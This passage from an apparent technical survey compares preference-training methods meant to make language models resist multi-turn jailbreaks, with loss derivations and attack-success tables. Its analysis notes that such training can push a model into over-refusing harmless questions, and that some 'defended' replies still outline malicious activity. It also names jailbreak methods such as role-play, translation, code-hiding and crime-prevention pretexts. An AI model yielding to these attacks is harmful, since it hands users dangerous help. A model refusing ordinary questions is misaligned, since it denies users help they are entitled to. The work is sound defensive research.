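In both cases the model rewrites its own reply to produce the chosen one. The rewriting prompt contains the conversation, names the hidden harmful question, and asks for a reply that stresses safety and avoids leading towards that question. The model that writes the chosen reply therefore has information that the model in training lacks. This matters little at the end of an attack, when the question is already in the history, but a great deal at turn 3, when the model in training has to infer the danger from $h_3$ alone. If the history contains clues, the model can learn to recognize them. Otherwise it can only learn to be more cautious about [topic] with every user.

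*MUSE* describes its method inconsistently in two places. The introduction mentions "weighting training examples using MCTS-derived risk scores" (MCTS is the tree search), but the printed loss is ordinary DPO without such weights. The ratio only determines whether a turn enters the dataset, so a turn that leads to harm 95% of the time gets the same weight as one that barely clears the threshold. The appendix also sets the threshold $\tau$ to 5, although the ratio is an average of zeros and ones and can't exceed 1. With that threshold, no intermediate turn would qualify, and MUSE-D would consist entirely of pairs from the ends of attacks. The 5 may come from the judge's ten-point scale, on which a score below 5 counts as a jailbreak, but the paper alone doesn't give enough information to reconstruct the selection.

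### How much the earlier turns add

*MUSE* compares MUSE-D with the original models and with plain DPO. The table gives ASR in percent on HarmBench goals. CoA (Chain of Attack) is an older multi-turn attack that works towards the goal in planned steps.

| Model | Attack | Original | Plain DPO | MUSE-D |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3-8B | CoA | 11.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | ActorAttack | 14.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
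| Llama-3-8B | MUSE-A | 36.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | CoA | 11.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | ActorAttack | 13.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | MUSE-A | 44.5 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CoA | 39.0 | 20.0 | 16.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ActorAttack | 57.0 | 38.5 | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MUSE-A | 78.5 | 54.5 | 47.5 |

MUSE-D has the lowest ASR in all nine rows, but plain DPO accounts for most of the improvement in eight of them. Against MUSE-A on Llama-3-8B, plain DPO lowers ASR by 32.5 points and MUSE-D lowers it by another 2. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 200 goals, so those 2 points would be four goals. Even the 7-point difference on Qwen2.5-7B could plausibly be due to chance. Only the difference against ActorAttack on Qwen2.5-7B is clearly too large to be chance, with an ASR of 38.5% for plain DPO and 14.5% for MUSE-D.

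The cause of even this difference is unclear, because neither the main text nor the appendix specifies what the plain DPO baseline was trained on. It might have used only the pairs from the ends of attacks, in which case the comparison isolates the effect of the high-risk turns. It might instead have used single-message pairs from BeaverTails, the safety dataset that supplied the harmful questions for MUSE-D, in which case the comparison mostly measures the value of including conversations in the training data. Distinguishing these effects would require training both versions on the same attack dialogues.

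The origin of the pairs probably explains some of the variation between models. All the pairs came from attacks on Llama-3-8B, so the data is on-policy for that model and off-policy for the other two. MUSE-D removes 96% of MUSE-A's successes on Llama-3-8B, 88% on Llama-3-70B and only 39% on Qwen2.5-7B. We would expect this order if pairs work better when they resemble the model's own text, since the two Llama models belong to the same family. But Qwen2.5-7B was also by far the easiest to attack before training, and three models are too few to tell which explanation is right.

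MUSE-D also helped against most single-message attacks, although its training data included none. On Llama-3-8B, the success rate of an attack that translates harmful requests into other languages fell from 80.0 to 42.5%. The success rate of PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites a prompt until it works, fell from 9.5 to 0%. The rate for an attack that hides the request in program code barely changed, from 27.5 to 26.0%, and on Qwen2.5-7B the rate for the translation attack didn't fall. Where MUSE-D helped, it probably did so because many of its pairs end with a blunt question, which gives the model practice at refusing openly harmful requests.

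### What the chosen reply should be before any harm

At turn 4 of the running example, the chosen reply is clearly a refusal or redirection. It is harder to pick at turn 3, where the original answer is harmless but later helps the attack. The developer can use either a refusal or a helpful answer that leaves out the risky part.

A refusal is the simplest preferred reply for the model to learn. It differs from the original $a_3$ from the first words, and it stops the attack before the user has anything to build on. But ordinary users also ask $u_3$. The pair marks a good answer to it as the worse reply, so training makes that answer less likely in all similar conversations. With enough such pairs, the model can easily lower the loss by refusing whenever [topic] comes up.

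A partial answer avoids this, but it is harder to write well because someone has to decide which part of $a_3$ is risky, and that usually depends on where the conversation is going. The chosen and rejected replies may share most of their content, so the model has to learn from the few sentences that differ. The attacker can also ask for the missing part in the next message, so this approach still needs a refusal at turn 4. A reply that only adds a warning withholds nothing. A partial answer still seems the better default for a question that is harmless in itself, because a mistake only makes the answer slightly less complete.

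MUSE-D lies somewhere between the two. Its rewriting prompt doesn't require a refusal, but tells the model to stress safety and avoid the hidden question. He et al., who compared several defences on Qwen2.5-7B, describe the resulting rewrites as often close to refusals. For their own dataset, they select middle turns that contributed to the harmful outcome of successful attacks, and discard those where the model had already refused. If the original reply was harmless, the rewrite must still answer the question, but leave out details that would make later misuse easier and limit the answer to legitimate purposes. If the reply was harmful, or was the last one in the attack, the rewrite refuses or redirects. Each pair uses the original reply as the rejected one. They used 2,248 pairs with rewrites that answer the question and 4,777 with rewrites that refuse or redirect for turn-level DPO.

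The table compares ASR in percent after training on these pairs, training on MUSE-D's released dataset, and SFT on SafeMTData. DAN is a collection of single prompts that tell the model to play a character without restrictions, and WildGuard contains single harmful requests in disguised and plain form.

| Training | ActorAttack | MUSE-A | Their own attacker | DAN | WildGuard, disguised | WildGuard, plain |
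|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 47.2 | 51.6 | 87.8 | 32.3 | 36.4 | 3.9 |
| SafeMTData, SFT | 3.1 | 9.4 | 28.3 | 12.7 | 41.8 | 9.0 |
| MUSE-D | 30.8 | 6.3 | 50.9 | 14.0 | 13.4 | 0.2 |
| Their pairs, harmful turns only | 17.6 | 1.3 | 10.1 | 8.7 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| Their pairs, all | 15.7 | 1.9 | 9.4 | 8.3 | 7.7 | 0.0 |

The full set of pairs does best on average, but SFT on SafeMTData does far better against ActorAttack, which generated that dataset. The pairs from He and colleagues also do better against the attacker that generated them. On single requests, training on any of the three preference datasets lowered ASR, while SFT raised it on both parts of WildGuard. This favours preference pairs, but it is not strong evidence for DPO as an objective, because the datasets also differ in size, source and content.

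He and colleagues' results for MUSE-D are hard to reconcile with those in *MUSE*, where training Qwen2.5-7B with MUSE-D reduced attack success more for ActorAttack (57.0 to 14.5%) than for MUSE-A (78.5 to 47.5%). He and colleagues found the reverse, with a modest drop for ActorAttack (47.2 to 30.8%) and a steep one for MUSE-A (51.6 to 6.3%). They used the released data and followed the published configuration, so the training should have been much the same. The two evaluations used different judges, and the attacks were weaker against the untrained model in He and colleagues' evaluation, but neither difference obviously explains the reversal. At the least, the 24-point advantage over plain DPO against ActorAttack, the clearest result in favour of MUSE-D, needs replication.

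He and colleagues' last two rows differ only in whether the training data includes the partial answers, so they bear directly on what to do at turn 3. Adding the partial answers lowered ASR from 17.6 to 15.7% against ActorAttack and from 10.1 to 9.4% against their own attacker, and raised it from 1.3 to 1.9% against MUSE-A. The percentages fit 159 goals, so these changes amount to three goals, one goal and one goal. The partial answers therefore seem to have had no measurable effect on safety, and nearly all of the protection seems to come from refusals at harmful turns, though He and colleagues take the result as support for intervening early.

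The partial answers could still be worthwhile if they preserved helpfulness. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, was 35.6% with them and 32.0% without, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 84.5% and 83.5%. He and colleagues connect these results to avoiding unnecessary refusals, but exam questions are a poor test of that. They report no over-refusal benchmark, and none of the pairs they describe has a helpful answer as the chosen reply and a refusal as the rejected one. Such a pair would use the original $a_3$ and a refusal of $u_3$. The descriptions of Red Queen Guard and MUSE-D don't mention pairs of this kind either, so in all three datasets only the regularization toward the reference model limits refusals of harmless questions.

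## Preference pairs over whole conversations

A trajectory-level pair consists of two continuations from the same starting point, each several turns long, and a judge ranks them by whether harm resulted. The developer doesn't have to decide which turn went wrong, as they would when building a turn-level pair.

In the running example, the rejected continuation is the original conversation, in which the model supplies [harmful detail] at turn 4. To produce a chosen continuation, the developer can return to $h_2$, sample a different reply, and let the attacker and the model continue from there. If the model provides nothing harmful before the turn limit, the new conversation becomes the chosen continuation. Unlike a turn-level pair, it includes replies to later histories that the original never reached, such as one in which the user tries again after a redirection.

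### Summing over the replies

Writing $\ell(a_t)$ for the log-ratio of a reply, as before, the loss is DPO on the sums of the log-ratios:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{traj}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T^+} \ell(a_t^+) - \sum_{t=1}^{T^-} \ell(a_t^-)\right].$$

Here $T^+$ and $T^-$ are the numbers of turns in the chosen and rejected conversations. The two conversations are identical up to the branch, so the log-ratios of the replies before it cancel.

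The sums leave out the user's messages. A conversation's probability is the product of the probabilities of the model's replies and the user's messages, and training changes only the probabilities of the replies. The user's factors are therefore the same under the model and its reference, so they cancel in the ratio. A trainer that includes the user tokens has to score them with the model's own probabilities, which do change. The model can then widen the margin by getting worse at predicting the attacker's messages, which does not make it safer.

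Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, measured this effect in models that solve math problems with a Python interpreter, whose output takes the place of the user's messages. Masking that output raised accuracy by 1.1 to 2.5 points compared with training on it, for all four models on both test sets.

Now suppose the two branches of a three-turn conversation share the first reply, and $\beta = 0.1$. The later replies have log-ratios of $+1$ and $+1$ in the chosen branch and $-1$ and $-4$ in the rejected one. The margin is $0.1 \times (2 - (-5)) = 0.7$, and the gradient weight is $0.1 \times \sigma(-0.7) = 0.033$. Training pushes up the log-probability of both chosen replies and pushes down that of both rejected ones, all with this same weight.

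Suppose the first of the two rejected replies is harmless and the second supplies [harmful detail]. The loss weights both replies equally. If their log-ratios were $-4$ and $-1$ instead, the margin would still be 0.7, so a model can reach a low loss largely by unlearning the harmless reply.

### Why the normalizing terms need not cancel

In single-turn DPO, the term $\beta \log Z(h)$ cancels because both replies answer the same history. If we add up the single-turn rewards over a conversation, the difference between the two branches contains

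$$\beta\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T^+} \log Z(h_t^+) - \sum_{t=1}^{T^-} \log Z(h_t^-)\right].$$

The two conversations share the same histories up to and including the branching turn, so the $Z$ terms for those histories cancel. In the three-turn case, that leaves $Z(h_3^+)$ and $Z(h_3^-)$, which need not be equal because they belong to different conversations.

Xiong and colleagues show that the real obstacle is narrower than this expression suggests. They treat the conversation as a series of decisions and give each history a value $V(h)$, the best score the model can expect from there on, after the penalty for leaving the reference model. A reply then earns credit for the value of the history it leads to, and most of the normalizing terms cancel between neighbouring turns. For the optimal model, the score $u$ of a whole conversation becomes

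$$u = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(a_t) + V(h_1) + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\left[V(h_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\,V(h_{t+1})\right].$$

The expectation is over the user messages that could have followed $a_t$. Two conversations with the same opening message share $V(h_1)$, so only the last sum can distort the comparison between them. That sum measures luck, or how much better or worse the user's actual messages were for the model than average.

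If the history fully determines the next message, the luck term is zero and the summed loss is correct. A Python interpreter usually meets this condition, because the same code gives the same output. Xiong and colleagues call the resulting method multi-turn DPO, or M-DPO. Its loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{traj}}$ with the outside messages masked. (The paper's printed formula swaps the chosen and rejected terms.) They warn that the loss is biased when the other party is a person or another language model, as in most attack dialogues. They suggest estimating the luck term with a separate value model and adding it to the margin, but leave this for future work.

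Scripted attacks are an exception. M-DPO is exact when the user's messages are fixed in advance, because the next message is not random, but this covers only attackers who don't adapt.

To illustrate the size of the bias, suppose a safe conversation scores 1 and a harmful one 0, with $\beta = 0.1$ and one reply to go. The attacker sends either a weak message, after which the reference model stays safe 90% of the time, or a strong one, after which it stays safe 20% of the time. The two histories have values of about 0.99 and 0.84. If the chosen conversation drew the weak message and the rejected one drew the strong message, luck accounts for 0.15 of the difference in score.

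Adding an offset of 0.15 to the earlier margin of 0.7 would lower the gradient weight from 0.033 to 0.030 without changing the direction of any push. These numbers are invented, and the offset can grow as luck adds up over many turns. Still, for attack dialogues, the missing term seems a smaller worry than the equal penalty on harmless and harmful replies, which exact normalization wouldn't remove.

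M-DPO worked well in mathematics. Xiong and colleagues sampled 30 solutions per problem, paired one that reached the right final answer with one that didn't, and repeated the process for three rounds. Gemma-1.1-7B, already fine-tuned for the task, gained 6.4 points on GSM8K, reaching 83.9%, and 5.1 points on the harder MATH set, reaching 51.2%. Most of the gain came from replacing the reference model with the latest model after every round. With the original reference throughout, accuracy reached only 79.9% on GSM8K and 48.0% on MATH, so for this model the choice of reference mattered more than the masking.

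### DMPO and its discount

*Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) deals with the normalizing terms by changing the penalty. Ordinary DPO penalizes differences between the model and its reference separately for each history. DMPO instead penalizes differences between their occupancy measures. An occupancy measure records how often a model reaches a given history and gives a given reply there, with each turn weighted $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. It is a single distribution over all combinations of history and reply, so it needs one normalizing constant $Z$ instead of one per history.

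A constant still doesn't cancel if one conversation has more turns than the other, because it then appears more often on one side. Shi and colleagues therefore divide each side by the sum of its discounts, which turns the sum into a weighted average. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DMPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T^+} \phi(t,T^+)\,\ell(a_t^+) - \sum_{t=1}^{T^-} \phi(t,T^-)\,\ell(a_t^-)\right]\right),$$

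$$\phi(t,T) = \frac{\gamma^{t-1}\left(1-\gamma^{T-t+1}\right)}{1-\gamma^{T}}.$$

Early replies get more weight because the discount favours them directly and because they count again at each later turn, since the chance of reaching a late history depends on every reply before it. The table gives the weights for a five-turn conversation.

| Reply | Plain sum | DMPO, γ = 0.9 | DMPO, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
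| $a_1$ | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $a_2$ | 1 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| $a_3$ | 1 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| $a_4$ | 1 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| $a_5$ | 1 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

For the running example, these weights are close to the reverse of what a developer would want. The first harmful reply, $a_4$, gets a third of the weight of $a_1$ with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a tenth with $\gamma = 0.5$. Weighting early replies more heavily suits tasks where the first mistake ruins the rest, but it would suit attack dialogues only if the early replies caused the later harmful ones.

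The weights also depend on the length of the conversation, so a shared beginning no longer cancels completely. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a shared second reply has weight 0.63 in a chosen conversation of three turns and 0.76 in a rejected one of five. Training then makes that reply slightly less likely, only because the rejected conversation is longer. Counting turns from the point where the conversations branch would avoid this.

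Shi and colleagues tested DMPO on three simulated tasks: online shopping (WebShop), elementary science experiments (ScienceWorld) and household chores (ALFWorld). When the rejected attempts included repeated actions and meaningless words, DMPO beat ordinary DPO in eight of ten comparisons. The gains were at most 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the larger of the two losses was 0.041. After the researchers removed those noisy attempts, Llama-2-7B scored 0.724 with DMPO on familiar ScienceWorld tasks and 0.685 with ETO, an earlier method that applies the plain summed loss to whole trajectories. On WebShop the two methods scored nearly the same, at 0.701 and 0.698.

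A smaller $\gamma$, which reduces the influence of later steps, worked better when the rejected attempts were noisy, and a larger $\gamma$ worked better when they were clean. As the noisy attempts grew longer, performance fell quickly with DPO but held up with DMPO. This is good evidence for some form of length control, but it doesn't show that the occupancy measure is the reason for DMPO's advantage. Shi and colleagues describe DMPO as an approximation, since no loss can optimize the objective exactly in every changing environment. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) applies DMPO to agents that work in a command-line terminal, pairing higher- and lower-scoring attempts in the same environment.

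### Comparing only the stretch around the error

In *SDPO*, Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025; not the group behind *SHALLOWDEFEND*) object that whole-conversation pairs treat every turn of a bad conversation as bad, including turns without errors. They also argue that DMPO counts the discount twice and that its length normalization lacks a proper justification.

Their alternative, segment-level DPO (SDPO), starts from a conversation with a poor outcome. GPT-4o locates the turn where the model went wrong, and the model produces five new continuations from just before that turn. If the best one has a better outcome, GPT-4o selects the stretch of it that made the difference. The rejected side is a stretch of equal length from the original conversation. For a segment that starts at the erroneous turn $e$ and covers $n$ replies, the loss is

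$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \sum_{t=e}^{e+n-1}\left[\ell(a_t^+) - \ell(a_t^-)\right]\right).$$

Because the segments have equal length, a constant $Z$ appears equally often on both sides and cancels. But the rest of the derivation has a gap. With the occupancy measure that Ma, Kong and colleagues define, early replies again count repeatedly, so the replies in a three-turn segment get weights of 3, 2 and 1, whereas the published loss weights them equally. The loss is better understood as M-DPO on part of a conversation, in which case it shares M-DPO's trouble with unpredictable users.

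The test domain is SOTOPIA, a set of role-played social situations, such as negotiations, in which each side has a private goal. A judge model rates goal achievement from 0 to 10. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B paired with either a copy of itself or GPT-4o. All preference methods start from the SFT model.

| Training | Pair covers | Goal, with own copy | Goal, with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---:|---:|
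| SFT | – | 7.81 | 7.53 |
| DPO | one turn | 7.95 | 7.80 |
| ETO | whole conversation | 8.29 | 8.02 |
| DMPO | whole conversation | 8.28 | 8.00 |
| SDPO | selected segment | 8.56 | 8.13 |

Whole conversations beat single turns here, and segments beat both. ETO and DMPO perform almost identically, so DMPO's normalization made no visible difference in this domain. SDPO's lead over them is less certain. Ma, Kong and colleagues also tried a fixed segment length of three turns. It scored 8.40 with the model's own copy, and automatic selection scored 8.56. But 89% of the automatically selected segments were also three turns long, so the two datasets must have been nearly the same. Since each result also comes from a single test, part of the 0.16 difference may be noise.

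Segments of unequal length did much worse. When the rejected segment was two turns longer than the chosen one, training collapsed and the model could no longer hold a conversation. When the chosen segment was two turns longer, the model still worked but scored lower than with equal segments. Ma, Kong and colleagues attribute this to the uncancelled $Z$. A simpler and at least equally plausible explanation is that a longer rejected segment makes training lower the probability of more text than it raises, and the loss doesn't limit how far that probability can fall. A constant offset from $Z$ would change only the size of the updates, so it is unlikely to have caused the collapse.

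### What is known about safety

There appears to be no published test of whether preference pairs over whole attack conversations reduce multi-turn jailbreaks. In October 2026, Ma and colleagues described existing training-based defences as supervising the response. The preference pairs in *MUSE* and in He and colleagues' work compare replies at a single turn, and Li and colleagues' *TRACE* trains on single requests even though it defines risk over the whole conversation.

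The closest test is on agents that use tools. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on pairs of whole trajectories from ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks with simulated tools. The trajectories came from 27 language models, and a judge scored each one from 0 to 3 for safety. Each pair contained two trajectories for the same task, with safety scores at least 2 points apart.

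The trained models became much safer on tasks they hadn't seen, and 84% of the gain remained after a second round of training on helpfulness alone. One of the four models had contributed no trajectories to the data, and its results were similar to the others'. A judgement on the whole trajectory can therefore teach safer behaviour even when nobody marks the step that went wrong. However, most ToolEmu requests are legitimate, and the danger comes from the model acting carelessly, for example by deleting important files to free disk space. The experiment also has no turn-level comparison, and across all its training configurations safer models tended to be less helpful.

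The advantage of whole conversations in SOTOPIA may not carry over to attacks. Success in a negotiation depends on several turns working together, but in He and colleagues' turn-level experiments, nearly all of the protection came from refusals at harmful turns. If that holds generally, a whole-conversation pair mostly adds replies that don't need to change.

### Choosing between a turn and a trajectory

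Trajectory-level pairs take less work to label than turn-level pairs because the judge in the attack loop already gives a verdict on each conversation, which is all the developer needs to rank two of them. He et al. had to do much more to build their turn-level pairs. They masked one turn at a time in 4,464 successful attack dialogues and checked whether the harmful outcome changed, which identified 2,528 middle turns that the attacks depended on. They then had to sort the replies by harm and rewrite them.

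But the effort saved on labels can be lost to extra sampling, because the chosen conversation has to be safe. In He and colleagues' experiments, the attacker succeeded on 87.8% of goals against the untrained Qwen2.5-7B. If every attempt had that chance of success, five fresh attempts at a goal would all end in harm 52% of the time, leaving the developer without a chosen conversation. Success rates vary between goals, so the missing pairs would mostly be for the goals where the model is weakest. A turn-level pair needs only one safe reply, which a model can write on request.

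The label on a whole conversation is also a noisy label for each reply in it. Some of the noise averages out over many pairs, since harmless answers also occur in chosen conversations, while clearly harmful ones should occur only in rejected ones. But a harmless answer that often precedes an attack will still appear more often in rejected conversations, and the model will learn to avoid it, whether or not it should. A compromise is to compare replies at one turn but score them by what happens later. *MTSA* (2025) tests this kind of method against SFT and DPO.

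Length is a problem mainly for trajectory-level pairs, because turn-level pairs can differ in reply length but not in the number of turns. If the attack loop stops at the first unsafe reply, rejected conversations end early while chosen ones run to the turn limit. The chosen conversations may still have fewer tokens, because refusals tend to be short and harmful answers long. Cutting both conversations to the same number of turns doesn't fix this difference in tokens. Padding the conversation with fewer turns is no better. *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization* (2026) explains that, for agents that operate phone apps, the filler steps carry no preference but still enter the loss.

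Differences in the user's messages are the hardest to remove. In a turn-level pair, both replies answer the same message, so the comparison is fair. After two conversations branch, the attacker may push harder in one than in the other, and the verdict then partly reflects the attacker's behaviour. Starting both continuations shortly before the error, as SDPO does, reduces this effect. Fixing the user's messages removes it completely, but the follow-ups may then no longer fit the model's replies.

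## Crediting an early reply with later harm

Two replies can both look harmless and still lead to different outcomes. A turn-level pair doesn't capture this difference if the judge finds nothing wrong with either reply, and a trajectory-level pair blames every reply after the branch equally. An intermediate method compares two replies at one turn, runs both conversations to the end, scores each reply by the outcome of its conversation, and applies the loss only to those two replies.

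*MTSA* applies this idea to attack dialogues. Its loss comes from REFUEL, an algorithm that Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) introduced for ordinary conversations in *Regressing the Relative Future*.

### One round of MTSA

MTSA trains an attacker model and a target model against each other. For the target, a round has five steps:

1. The attacker, which has already learned from synthetic attack dialogues, holds a conversation of up to five turns with the target. Each round uses 600 harmful goals, plus 1,000 harmless prompts to keep the target useful.
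2. Where the target gave a harmful reply, it gets a safe alternative. In the running example, $a_4^+$ joins the original $a_4^-$. In the first round the alternative is a rewrite guided by a safety prompt, and in later rounds it comes from the target's own samples.
3. The conversation continues separately from each reply.
4. A reward model called ArmoRM gives each finished conversation a score that combines safety and helpfulness. The highest- and lowest-scoring versions form the pair.
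5. Training adjusts the target until the difference between the two replies' log-ratios matches the difference between the two final scores.

The attacker then trains with DPO on its own preference pairs, and the next round starts from the two updated models. The experiments ran for three rounds.

Turn-level DPO could use the same two replies at turn 4, but continuing the conversation also tests the safe one. If $a_4^+$ declines politely but leaves something the user can exploit in $u_5$, the conversation that follows may end badly, and $a_4^+$ then loses its advantage.

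The credit may not reach far back, though. In the first round, MTSA branches only at replies that were already harmful, so it samples no alternative to the harmless $a_3$. The paper doesn't specify which turns it resamples in later rounds. REFUEL picks the turn at random, so it can also branch at harmless replies.

### From final scores to a loss

REFUEL gives each reply a value $Q(h,a)$, which is the average final score if the model gives reply $a$ after history $h$ and then carries on as usual. The algorithm solves the same problem as DPO, with $Q$ as the reward, $1/\eta$ in place of $\beta$, and the model from the start of the round as the reference. The normalizing term cancels, as it does in turn-level DPO. With $\ell$ for a log-ratio as before, the optimal model satisfies

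$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\ell(a^+) - \ell(a^-)\right] = Q(h,a^+) - Q(h,a^-).$$

Nobody knows $Q$, but the final score of a single continuation is an unbiased estimate of it. Gao and colleagues therefore run one continuation from each reply, take the final scores $R^+$ and $R^-$, and train the model to bring the two sides together:

$$\mathcal{L} = \left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\ell(a^+) - \ell(a^-)\right] - \left[R^+ - R^-\right]\right)^2.$$

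The square covers the whole difference, including the log-ratios. *MTSA* uses the same loss for its target model.

Squaring the loss also avoids the bias that random variation in the attacker's messages causes in DPO on whole conversations. A squared loss is lowest at the average of its targets, so a weak attacker message that happens to follow one reply adds noise to the target but no bias, and the noise averages out over enough continuations.

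The number of continuations needed can be large, however. Suppose the conversation ends in harm 75% of the time after $a_3$ and 50% of the time after a more careful answer, and score a safe ending 1 and a harmful one 0. The true gap in average score is 0.25. For a single pair of continuations, the careful answer's score minus $a_3$'s is 1 in 37.5% of cases, 0 in 50%, and −1, which favours the wrong reply, in 12.5%. Estimating the gap with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 44 pairs.

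The signal is much less noisy at turn 4, because the harmful reply is already part of the conversation and should lower the final score whatever happens next. Scoring replies by how the conversation ends is therefore most reliable at the turns where an ordinary judge could have labelled the replies without seeing the ending.

MTSA keeps the highest- and lowest-scoring versions, which may make the noise worse. If it chooses from more than two, which ones it keeps depends partly on luck, so the gap between their scores will tend to overstate the real difference between the replies.

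### What a gap of 0.6 asks for

Suppose the conversation that follows the safe reply scores 0.8 and the one that follows the harmful reply scores 0.2. With $\eta = 1$, the target for the difference in log-ratios is 0.6. DPO would use only the fact that 0.8 is higher. The table compares the two losses at three points in training, with $\beta = 1$ for DPO.

| Difference in log-ratios | Regression loss | DPO loss |
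|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.693 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.437 |
| 2 | 1.96 | 0.127 |

The regression loss reaches zero at 0.6 and rises beyond it, so training corrects the model if it overshoots, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling. If the final scores were 0.51 and 0.49, the regression's target difference would be only 0.02, while the DPO column would stay the same. Regression should therefore help with early replies, where many pairs differ only slightly.

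The practical effect of the graded target depends on its scale. Log-ratios use natural logarithms, so a difference of 0.6 multiplies the ratio of the safe reply's probability to the harmful one's by about 1.8. If the harmful reply was initially 100 times as likely as the safe one, it would still be about 55 times as likely after perfect training. A larger $\eta$ raises the target, but *MTSA* lists only a "beta" of 0.1 and no value for $\eta$.

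Ma and colleagues ran into this problem when they retrained Qwen3-8B with MTSA. They first normalized the reward gap, which gave a target of roughly 1. Training reached that target but did not change the model's behaviour. When they restored the original scale, the target rose to about 350, comparable to the margin plain DPO reached on the same pairs, and the method worked.

A target of 350 requires the relative likelihood to change by a factor of about $10^{152}$. A pair with a tenth of that reward gap would still require a factor of about $10^{15}$, which is more than enough to make the rejected reply vanishingly unlikely. At this scale the size of the gap hardly affects what the model says, and the regression probably behaves much like DPO. The graded target would matter only at some intermediate scale, and neither paper reports searching for one.

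### Training on histories the model no longer produces

The main argument for MTSA over last-turn training is that last-turn training treats everything before the final reply as fixed context. In the running example, the model might learn to refuse after an $h_5$ that contains four replies from an older version of itself or from a different model. Once deployed, it writes $a_1$ to $a_4$ itself and the user responds to those, so the history at turn 5 may look quite different. Statisticians call this mismatch between training and deployment inputs covariate shift. *MTSA* adds that harm accumulates over a conversation, so a model trained only at the last turn will generalize poorly.

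This argument combines two choices: who writes the histories and which turns carry loss. Gao and colleagues tested them separately, although on ordinary conversations rather than attacks. They trained Llama-3-8B on UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning tasks, with Llama-3.1-70B playing the user. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's replies with the original model's in 500 test conversations. All four versions in the table sample both replies from the model being trained and use a squared loss. The figures are win rates in percent, so 50 means no better than the original.

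| Histories from | Turns trained | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Average, turns 1–5 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Existing dataset | Last only | 60.0 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| Existing dataset | Any | 58.3 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| The model itself | Last only | 55.2 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| The model itself (REFUEL, first round) | Any | 54.6 | 59.4 | 56.3 |

Last-turn training on dataset histories gives the best first replies and the worst fifth replies, as expected under covariate shift. Switching to the model's own histories raises the win rate at turn 5 by 9.4 points, and training at any turn instead of only the last adds another 1.6 points. With 500 conversations, each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the 1.6-point gain could easily be noise.

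Gao and colleagues also ran a version with the user's questions fixed in advance, as in a scripted attack. Future credit looks better here. With the model's own histories, it raised the win rate over the whole conversation from 73.4 to 79.6% on UltraInteract, and from 80.2 to 82.8% on Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless dialogues. But on UltraInteract, training at any turn with dataset histories gave a win rate of only 34.4%, far worse than no training. Using the model's own histories seems to matter more than future credit, and last-turn training can use them too.

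Even so, when the user is an attacker, training on the model's own histories corrects only the model's side of the mismatch. REFUEL has a guarantee that it can match any policy its training data covers, but the guarantee assumes that users behave the same way after training, whereas attackers look for whatever still works. MTSA updates its attacker in every round because a changed target may have new weaknesses.

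### Attack success over three rounds

The table shows ASR in percent for Zephyr-7B-beta, an open chat model from 2023, before training and after each round. BeaverTails is the only single-turn test.

| Test | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MTSA's own attacker | 74.5 | 42.5 | 30.5 | 23.5 |
| ActorAttack | 43.5 | 24.5 | 17.0 | 12.5 |
| Red Queen | 57.5 | 31.0 | 24.5 | 19.5 |
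| CoSafe | 41.2 | 27.6 | 21.8 | 18.8 |
| BeaverTails | 24.5 | 16.5 | 14.0 | 11.5 |

ASR fell in every round on every test, and the target never trained on dialogues from ActorAttack or Red Queen. For Llama-2-7B, the other model in the experiments, ASR against MTSA's own attacker fell from 50.5% to 24.0%. For Zephyr, 61 to 70% of the total drop in every row came in the first round, which was the round with rewritten safe replies at harmful turns. Most of the improvement therefore coincided with the part of the method closest to ordinary turn-level training, although later rounds also had less room to improve.

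The drops are large enough to show that the method has an effect, but the test is biased in its favor. The 200 goals for MTSA's own attacker come from AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful instructions. The ActorAttack and Red Queen figures before training match the paper's AdvBench results, which suggests that those tests used AdvBench goals too. The pool of training goals includes 317 of the 520 instructions, and the paper doesn't mention separating training goals from test goals. If the researchers drew the 200 at random, about 120 of them would also be in the training pool. The result on CoSafe, which doesn't have this problem, is still good.

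Red Queen also resembles the training data more than it appears to. In one of the seed examples for MTSA's attacker, the user claims to be investigating a crime, which is close to Red Queen's pretext of preventing one.

The scoring is also lenient. GPT-4o rates each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counts as a successful attack, even though the judge's instructions define a 4 as a reply that contains explicitly prohibited content. A model could therefore lower its ASR by giving partial answers instead of complete ones. In the paper's own example of a successful defence, the trained model writes that it can't condone malicious activity, then outlines how such activity works. The judge rates this reply 2. A final score that rewards both helpfulness and safety could well encourage such replies, though one example isn't enough to show that it did.

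### Does the future reward explain the improvement?

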